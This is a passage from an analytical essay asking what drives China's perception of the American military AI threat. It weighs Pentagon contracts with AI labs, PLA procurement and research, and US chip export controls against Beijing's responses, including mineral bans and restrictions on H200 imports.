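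*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Paul Scharre, an American specialist on military AI, thinks US-China AI competition is better described as a security dilemma than an arms race. In a security dilemma, each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. A military contract might therefore make Beijing more afraid even if neither side is hostile, since a well-meaning American government would have signed it too.

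Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change as new officials arrive and existing ones change their minds, so a promise of restraint from one administration may not reassure a rival about the next. Beijing may likewise see Hegseth's contract terms as evidence about this administration more than about the United States in general, although the systems built under those terms could easily still be in use after he leaves office.

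### The worked example with intentions included

The worked example comes out very differently if a contract affects intentions as well as access. Capability stays at 10 throughout.

| Invented case | Access | Hostile use | Threat | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | |
| Contract makes access certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | +11% |
| Contract also raises hostile use | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | +78% |
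| Lower starting access | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Contract then makes access certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | +233% |

A rise from 4.5 to 8.0 is nearly as large as the rise from doubling capability, which took the threat to 9.0. If Beijing had thought access unlikely, the contract would more than triple the threat without changing Beijing's view of American intentions.

A starting value of 0.3 for access is hard to reconcile with Chinese writing from before 2025, which mostly assumed that the U.S. military could draw on American technology companies. The rise in hostile use to 0.8 is also large. Moving Beijing from even odds to 0.8 would require an action four times as likely from a hostile America as from a less hostile one, and none of the three actions in the earlier table comes close to that ratio.

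The three ratios can't simply be multiplied, because the actions are not independent. A military that uses a model for targeting has almost certainly put it on a classified network first. Multiplying the ratios would give about 3.2 and take Beijing's belief to 0.76. Counting only the targeting raises belief to 0.67 and the threat to 6.7, an increase of 48%. Counting only the classified deployment raises the threat to 6.0, an increase of a third. Both increases are well above the 11% from access alone, though the larger one depends on what American forces did in a war rather than on what the labs signed.

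### Plans that were already public

An obvious reply is that Beijing had known about American plans for military AI for years before the labs signed their contracts. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) recounts that the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan announced in late 2014, proposed using AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. The Department of Defense announced a public AI strategy in February 2019 (*DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019), and the Department of the Air Force website dates another to November 2023.

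This is a good reply to the plainly mistaken view that the contracts first revealed the Pentagon's interest in AI for a war with China.

But these plans could fail, because they depended on companies that the Pentagon did not control. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* notes that many of the relevant firms were unaccustomed to defence work and perhaps uninterested in it. The contracts showed that the frontier labs were willing to do it. That is mostly evidence of the Pentagon's access to the labs rather than of American intentions, so it supports the case only to the extent that Beijing had doubted the labs' willingness.

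The reply is less convincing when applied to the contract terms. Zhang Aoran lists the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and 2022 responsible AI strategy among the existing safeguards. In the 2026 memo, Hegseth introduced his account of responsible AI with the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". A Chinese analyst who had read the earlier strategies could still have learned from this that the Pentagon had become less willing to accept limits.

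Published plans also could not show how American forces would use the technology in combat. China began to transform its military strategy after watching American forces in the Gulf War of the early 1990s. If Chinese planners still learn mainly from American wars, the war with Iran may have influenced them more than any strategy or contract.

### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about how China should react.

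| | If models and chip controls matter most | If military integration matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Reactions follow major model releases and new export rules | Reactions follow contracts, changes in their terms and reports of use in war |
| Wording | Officials talk about containment, self-reliance and China's technological gap | Officials talk about militarisation, human control of weapons and companies that serve the armed forces |
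| Targets | Beijing retaliates against chip suppliers and puts money into domestic chips and models | Beijing penalises labs that supply the Pentagon, and the PLA invests in defeating AI-assisted targeting |

One event that fits the integration view is weak evidence for it. China's defence ministry issued its warning in March 2026, within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, as that view would predict, but the Iran war had begun at about the same time and could also have prompted the warning. Chinese military spending is even harder to interpret, because two rivals can modernise their forces at the same time without either responding much to the other.

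Comparisons between labs are more useful. If military integration matters most, Chinese officials should have become less wary of Anthropic relative to OpenAI once the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and turned to OpenAI, whereas the change should have made little difference if capability matters most. This test is imperfect because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which gives Beijing a separate reason to dislike the company. Reflection is a cleaner case because it joined the classified-network deals before it had released a model, so any Chinese alarm about it in May 2026 could hardly have been a response to what its models could do.

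If Beijing worries that military contracts let the Pentagon field new models faster, it should react more strongly to a new model from a lab that already supplies the Pentagon than to an equally capable one from a lab that does not. Some of the alarm that followed a model release would then be due to the contracts, and anyone who only counted reactions to releases would wrongly attribute it to the model's capability.

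## What has driven China's military AI programme

The rival predictions about model releases and military contracts both depend on China's military AI programme responding to something American. Chinese military interest in AI took off in 2015 and 2016, about a decade before the contracts. The labs' work for the Pentagon could not have prompted Chinese writers' interest in those years, when OpenAI was a new research group and Anthropic did not exist.

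### Counting Chinese articles

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, by Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University (2025), studies that interest through articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database. Zeng collected every article with both "military" and "intelligent" in its title, since the Chinese word for "intelligent" is also part of the usual term for AI. The search produced 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities and companies. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count the words.

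Ninety of the articles, or 64.2%, mention the United States, which appears more often than all other countries combined. Chinese writers measured their own progress against America's, usually with some anxiety, and borrowed American ideas, policies and vocabulary. Zeng found a good deal of admiration in the articles, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking.

The earliest article, by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, already has this tone. Qian described rapid American progress on AI that helps people make decisions, and thought China should "have some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone wrote about the subject for the next 27 years. The United States was far ahead in military technology for most of that time and showed it in the Gulf War, so an American lead was not enough to make Chinese officers write about AI.

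### A Pentagon plan and a game of Go

Zeng connects the change to two American successes. The first was the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in late 2014. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

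The other was AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what armed forces might do with the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned in another article that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

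According to Lawfare, PLA strategists considered AlphaGo's victories a turning point. Go is a contest of planning against an opponent, so they thought a program that mastered it might one day help to command troops. Learning from a game was unusual for an army that had traditionally looked for lessons in foreign wars, according to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*. But according to a Hoover Institution paper, China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority that the PLA gave to military innovation under Xi.

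The announcement and the match were about 16 months apart, and articles take months to write and publish, so a yearly count can't separate their effects. Zeng's sample also has no more than about 25 articles in any year. A rise in 2015 slightly favours the Pentagon plan as the cause, because the match wasn't played until 2016, but that rise would rest on a handful of articles. Xi also began a sweeping reorganisation of the PLA at the end of 2015, which could have led officers to look for new ideas regardless of what Washington did.

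Citations are also inconclusive. An engineer might cite a clear explanation of AlphaGo because it is useful, without being worried about the United States. Some Chinese writers drew on both military and civilian examples. In the article with the warning about catching up, Hu wrote that he had taken inspiration from AlphaGo and from Deep Green, an American military research project on software for commanders.

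Chinese readers learned from the Third Offset what the Pentagon wanted AI to do, and AlphaGo gave them a reason to think it might work. If Beijing judges a threat by multiplying capability by intention, each made the other more alarming, and there is no correct way to say which was the larger cause.

Both sides of the dispute about the labs can cite this history. Those who think capability matters most can point to a civilian program that played a board game, which unsettled the PLA without any military contract. The other side can point to a Pentagon announcement that unsettled the PLA before it had improved any American weapon.

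### How much the articles can show

Zeng does not compare these articles with Chinese military writing on other subjects, such as logistics or submarines, so it is hard to tell whether a share of 64.2% is unusually high. An article can also mention the United States in passing, or as an example to follow, without treating it as a threat.

Searching by title leaves out any article on drone swarms or unmanned submarines without both search terms in its title. It also favours enthusiasts, since most people who write about military AI want more of it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that AI might bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few other authors shared their caution. Zeng used only public sources and does not present the articles as the PLA's official position.

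The sample ends in 2022, so it cannot show how anyone reacted to the labs' contracts. Zeng's other work suggests that civilian products could still cause alarm. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that ChatGPT made the Chinese anxious about both falling behind and the security of the regime.

### The 2017 plan and "intelligentized" warfare

In 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for the future of AI and an AI research plan, and many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington was about to make AI a national priority. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Zeng notes that foreign analysts found the plan strikingly similar to its American counterpart, from the broad goals down to the recommendations.

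The plan is mostly about the economy, but it also calls for AI in military command, simulations and equipment. One of its six main tasks is to integrate military and civilian AI work more closely. Three months later, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*).

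Intelligentization is the third stage of the PLA's long modernization plan. The first, mechanization, gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft. The second, informatization, connects them through networks so that units can share data. In the third, the PLA is supposed to use AI to speed up decisions and automate some operations. The stages overlap, and the PLA is still working on the second.

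The idea soon became routine in official documents. China's 2019 defence white paper, quoted by War on the Rocks, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 told the military to speed up all three stages together. But as CSET points out, the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and it keeps the definition of the term vague. It is therefore hard to tell from doctrine alone whether events like the Pentagon contracts have changed its plans.

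Similarities between the American and Chinese strategies do not by themselves show that China is responding to a threat, because governments copy policies they admire as well as policies they fear. If the PLA starts using language models for planning because the Pentagon does, this will look like an arms race to an outside observer, but the PLA may simply think it is a good idea. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, describes how the PLA sees AI as a unique opportunity to gain an advantage, which would give it a reason to invest even if the United States posed no new threat.

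### The view that Beijing's course is set at home

Foreign specialists often study the PLA by asking how it would react to an American move. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, recalls hearing this question repeatedly at a recent conference and in war games. American planners naturally ask it, but it can make everything China does look like a reaction.

A third view is that Beijing's own aims drive its military AI programme. The Communist Party wants a modern military, control of Taiwan and an economy built on advanced technology, and it would want these even if no American lab had ever worked for the Pentagon.

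China's plan for military modernization is itself a reason to develop military AI. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that Chinese weapons advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" built on existing strengths in drones and missiles. Once an army has thousands of missiles and a network of sensors, using AI to match the two is an obvious next step.

The PLA's lack of combat experience also gives China a reason to pursue military AI. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) reports that Chinese leaders do not trust its chain of command to keep up in a fast-moving conflict. Software that predicts an enemy's movements and suggests a response could partly make up for officers' inexperience. China would still have this reason if every American AI contract ended.

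Taiwan fits this view less well. Beijing has its own aims for the island, whose future it considers a domestic matter, but much of the difficulty the PLA has to plan for in a war there comes from the ships, submarines and satellites that the US could use.

Industrial policy drives much of the Chinese AI spending that has no direct military purpose. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Williams's *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025) describes Xi's campaign for "new productive forces", meaning growth driven by AI and other emerging technologies. Local officials compete to carry it out because success helps their careers, and local governments supplied two-thirds of China's public money for science and technology in 2022. Even Moutai, which makes the liquor baijiu, has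 set up two funds that invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Williams thinks it did so mostly because the provincial government that controls it wanted to please Xi.

None of this required an American military contract, but the domestic aims are also partly about foreign competition. Williams lists protection against American restrictions among the reasons for Xi's campaign, and Xi has called innovation the "main battlefield of international competition". Chinese scholars also cite American military AI as a reason for China to build more. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, from Fudan University, concludes that China must strengthen its own ability to fight wars with AI. A June 2026 article in China-US Focus argues that each country speeds up its investment because it fears falling behind the other.

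The domestic view is much better at explaining why China has a military AI programme than at explaining the programme's speed. A government that had already decided to build these systems could still build them faster if it became alarmed.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement is a better test than doctrine because the PLA has to describe what it wants and pay for it. Two studies from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use documents the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

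For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of contracts for AI-related goods and services, ranging from language models to robots and logistics systems. About three-quarters of the notices include a price, and those contracts total $535.5 million. That is less than the $800 million the Pentagon might pay under its four awards to American labs in July 2025, but the comparison is loose because the Chinese figure excludes secret contracts and the American figure is a maximum.

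The number of awards was already rising before those American contracts. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report a 16% increase, but their counts give 20%. They exclude the first four months of 2023 because some of the records are missing. The stated value of the awards rose by 12.5%.

Established suppliers still won many contracts. CETC, whose researcher Wang Li had urged China in 2017 to catch up, won 90, more than any other state-owned company. He may have been sincere, but people in the defence industry have an obvious interest in describing the American threat as urgent.

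New suppliers were also common. McFaul and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that report no state ownership. China has been trying to bring its civilian and defence industries together since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods, so it did not need Silicon Valley's example to begin. It is much less clear whether that example made the PLA try harder.

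*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for bids. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas at once. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict political unrest, make deepfakes or recognise people by how they walk.

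Many of these requests were aimed at American forces. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was particularly interested in detecting US ships and submarines and in countering US satellites. PLA doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, command posts and communications that hold its forces together, and the PLA wants AI to help find those weak points. The United States is the obvious opponent, but Chinese planners saw its ships and satellites as a problem long before any AI lab had a military contract.

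In their Foreign Affairs article, Bresnick and colleagues write that several PLA projects closely resemble American ones. The PLA has asked for large numbers of small, cheap drones, much as the Pentagon did in its Replicator programme, and for networks like the American system that connects commanders, troops and weapons across the services. Other projects, such as tools for identifying the political views of foreign populations, have less in common with American programmes.

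The resemblance between the PLA's requests and Pentagon programmes is some of the best evidence that American military programmes influence what the PLA buys. It fits Zeng's finding that Chinese officers treat the United States as both a rival and a role model. But these are the Pentagon's own programmes, so the resemblance offers little evidence about the labs' influence. The requests also reflect the PLA's internal needs, especially the requests for software that could compensate for weak officers.

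### American models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers worry about American models, but they also use them. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to answer military questions and process intelligence. They trained the resulting model, ChatBIT, on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, and it isn't clear whether the PLA ever put it into service.

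Two years later, Reuters found more of this in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, over 60 of which Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed first (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista, 2026). Many used distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one case, researchers at a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code but could not put classified material into an outside company's model. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks.

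Not every example involved an American model or a weapon. Researchers at the North University of China, which works closely with the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media. A team at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone.

These researchers were plainly interested in what American models could do. Their interest supports the view that capability matters, but also the domestic view, because a military that wants better software will look for it anywhere. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also fairly old and modest by July 2026. The papers are a collection of examples, so they can't show whether Chinese researchers became more interested in OpenAI or Anthropic after the companies signed with the Pentagon.

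### No visible change after mid-2025

None of these sources usefully compares Chinese military AI before and after the labs' contracts of mid-2025. Zeng's articles stop in 2022, and both CSET datasets stop in December 2024, six months before OpenAI's first Pentagon award. Bresnick and colleagues say their documents come from the last three years, so they may have seen some later ones, but they do not compare the two periods.

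The CSET data are also a poor test of the rival explanation, because they begin in January 2023, just after Washington imposed its chip controls and OpenAI released ChatGPT. To look for the effect of those events, researchers would need to know how much AI the PLA was buying in 2021 and 2022.

If awards had grown by another 20%, the PLA would have published about 1,500 notices between May and December 2025. A much higher number would at least be consistent with a reaction to the labs' military contracts. But two years of data are a weak basis for a trend, and even if the contracts alarmed the PLA in July, it would have needed time to set a budget, issue requests and make awards.

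DeepSeek's models, which gave the PLA a strong Chinese alternative to American ones, could also explain any surge in purchases in 2025. By the end of February 2025, more than three months before the Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI, military procurement records showed Chinese companies adopting DeepSeek's technology, according to the NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. That October, Reuters found DeepSeek named in several PLA procurement documents, as The Decoder's *Reuters* reported. Anyone who simply compared 2024 with the second half of 2025 would probably conclude that the Pentagon's contracts had led to some purchases that were really due to a better Chinese product.

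In March 2026, Table.Media's *AI arms race* reported that China's next Five-Year Plan would further speed up military AI. The previous plan had also directed the PLA to accelerate, so the new one doesn't mark a clear change in policy either.

A longer series would help, particularly one that separated language models from drones and other AI, but it may be difficult to build. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and China has tightened control over information about what its military buys.

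## How Beijing has responded to chip export controls

Beijing's response to the chip controls is easier to follow than the PLA's purchases because both governments publish most of their trade restrictions. Washington also loosened the controls in 2025 and 2026 before tightening them again, so there is some evidence of how Beijing responds to looser controls.

### What the rules restrict

The export rules of October 2022 covered advanced chips, chipmaking machines and related technical support. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* calls them the biggest shift in decades in American policy on exporting technology to China. According to The Cairo Review, the rules also applied to non-American companies, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will.

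Nvidia kept selling to China by designing weaker chips that met the rules. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. In 2023 Washington changed the performance limits to cover chips designed to fall just below the old ones, and Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20. The 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and more software tools, and put many more Chinese chip companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist.

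In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing rules worldwide, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the extension. Chinese companies could therefore keep renting American chips in data centres in places like Singapore. The Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. They also need one for overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Existing data centres have 90 days to get approval.

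In an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan says the Biden administration targeted "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". Officials had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but in her view the controls kept spreading to more of them. She describes the second Trump administration as more willing to make deals, but also as trying to get the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. Despite these differences, she thinks all three administrations since 2017 have treated China as America's most important competitor in AI.

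Other Chinese experts see less of a plan behind Washington's actions. In Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says the United States is "in a state of panic" over Chinese AI. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blames the November 2026 rule on domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. If Chen is right, Beijing can't infer much about American intentions from the rule, because an administration with no hostile plan might have issued it to quiet Congress.

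### How a chip shortage limits a model

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it as it processes huge amounts of text. Larger models and more text require more calculation, which a lab spreads over thousands of chips. With fewer or slower chips, the lab has to train a smaller model or wait longer.

Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025), a Reuters report, says the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. If that ratio held throughout training, a run that took three months on 10,000 H200s would take nearly a year and a half on 10,000 H20s.

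AI models also need chips after training, to compute each answer. A lab without enough chips has to limit how many people use its model or how long the model works on each task. Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. "The training of leading Chinese AI models still relies on Nvidia cards," Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters in December 2025.

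Chinese labs have adapted to the controls in several ways. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to a House committee in April, describes models that run only part of the network for each piece of text, and others that store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Labs also train on the outputs of stronger American models, smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to stop it. He estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones.

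Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for effects outside the big labs. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese programmers also made more copies of open-source language-model projects to build on. The average rise was 0.143 copies per project per week, against 0.012 for American projects. This effect is small, about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and it is a correlation. What programmers did may also have little to do with what the government feared.

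### Bans on mineral exports

China has retaliated most sharply by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Semiconductors, satellites and weapons use some of these materials.

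VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) traces the restrictions to a December 2024 commerce ministry notice on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most observers saw the notice as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls.

| Date | Chinese measure | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
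| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban in principle on dual-use exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earth elements | Rare earth exports still far below earlier levels |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

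The suspensions came from a truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The chip rule that Washington issued on 16 November 2026 tested that truce. The next day, the foreign ministry condemned the rule and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban run out on 27 November, but it extended the suspension by two months.

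Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, has a plausible explanation for this restraint. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, she says Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the American administration and see Trump as their best hope of preventing more. The Chinese account of that week's summit did not mention chip controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*.

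### Replacing American chips

China was already investing in its own chip industry before the controls, but Chan thinks American restrictions made the effort far more urgent. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and further controls followed in October 2022 and 2023. Chan says these measures together "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system". China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls, especially in semiconductors.

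Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. But these figures don't show how good Chinese chips have become, because both Washington and Beijing kept Nvidia's products from Chinese buyers for much of 2025.

It is hard to say how much the Chinese state has spent on chipmaking because of the controls. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, but robotics is one of its key targets and he does not say how much will go to chips. He also reports government support for Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, without giving a sum.

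Cai doubts that foreign pressure automatically makes China stronger. She expects it to raise costs first, then prompt a push to replace American products, and lead to a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies duplicate one another's work or settle for poor substitutes, she says, the pressure could entrench the gap.

### Why so few H200s reached China

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But by December, Chinese officials had discouraged leading technology companies from using the chip and in some cases banned it, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Reuters reported that the Chinese government had also barred state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

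That month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. A rule published on 15 January 2026 required officials to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming against approval. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and the chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff.

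ByteDance and Alibaba were eager to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing hesitated. It held emergency meetings in December and considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200 (Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). In January it agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. By May, Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Reuters attributed the guidance to unspecified changes on the American side.

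Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). American permission was no longer the main obstacle. The administration had licensed nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures a House committee released in November.

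In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 chips delivered under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

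The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, at a time when Chinese companies were ordering a much weaker Nvidia card at a list price of nearly $12,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sales, some of the chips may have come through other sellers, or the estimate may be too high.

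On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. H200 exports had grown from almost nothing in July to a sizeable trade by October.

### Whether suspicion eased

There is little sign that the looser American rules eased any suspicion the chip controls had caused in Beijing. Chinese officials became stricter about buying American chips in the months after Washington became more willing to sell them.

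American officials' defense of the sales may have made Beijing more wary of them. According to Asia Financial, White House AI adviser David Sacks and others argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and its competitors from trying harder to catch up. Trump made a similar argument. These arguments were public, so a Chinese official could see the H200 as another way of keeping China behind. Washington had also banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, which gave Beijing another reason to avoid depending on American chips.

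The loosening was also limited, as Washington continued to ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Under that policy, China would have better chips than before but would still be behind.

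Chinese commentators were wary when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after Trump intervened. Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned that month amid a scandal. Global Times urged China to "remain vigilant", and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that for Beijing "the decisive question is whether Washington changes the restrictions themselves". Both comments appear in Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026).

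Relations improved in some ways. Beijing suspended the mineral bans, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, described the latest extension of the suspension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). So Beijing became easier to bargain with but remained unwilling to rely on American chips.

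Beijing's response to Washington allowing Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025 is a weak test of what drives its view of the American AI threat. Most of the chip controls stayed in place, so they could still be the main driver. The Pentagon announced its awards to four labs the same month, so growing military integration may have cancelled out any reassurance from the H20 decision. Beijing might also have kept Nvidia's chips out anyway to protect Huawei.

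### Economic injury and military threat

The chip controls hurt Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

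China's official protests in November 2026 were mostly about economic harm rather than a military threat. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion" and said it harmed Chinese companies and global supply chains (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry promised to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but this phrase is so standard that it is weak evidence of military fears.

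Beijing has restricted mineral exports in response to the chip controls, but this doesn't show that it sees them as a military threat. It also restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 in response to Trump's worldwide tariffs, which were an ordinary trade measure.

Beijing has suspended the clause of its December 2024 notice that banned exports of gallium and the other materials to American buyers in general, but has kept the clause that bans dual-use exports to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund made the same distinction to VOA. The difference suggests that Beijing was willing to trade away its commercial retaliation and less willing to help supply the American armed forces. The military ban may also just copy American restrictions on military buyers in China, and keeping it probably hurts Beijing less than a general ban would. It cannot have been a response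 to the labs' contracts, because Beijing imposed it six months before OpenAI signed its first one.

Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 is also partly about security. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through the United States on the way. This fear of spying or sabotage in Chinese data centres is quite different from a fear of American forces using AI against China. Security concerns also do not explain why Beijing allowed some H200s for training but wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips. Protecting a domestic industry explains this better, because Chinese chips already ran models reasonably well.

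The economic harm could become a military problem over time. If a lack of chips leaves Chinese labs with weaker models, the PLA will have weaker models to choose from. How much this worries Beijing depends on whether it expects the American armed forces to use the better American models.

### The military reason for the controls

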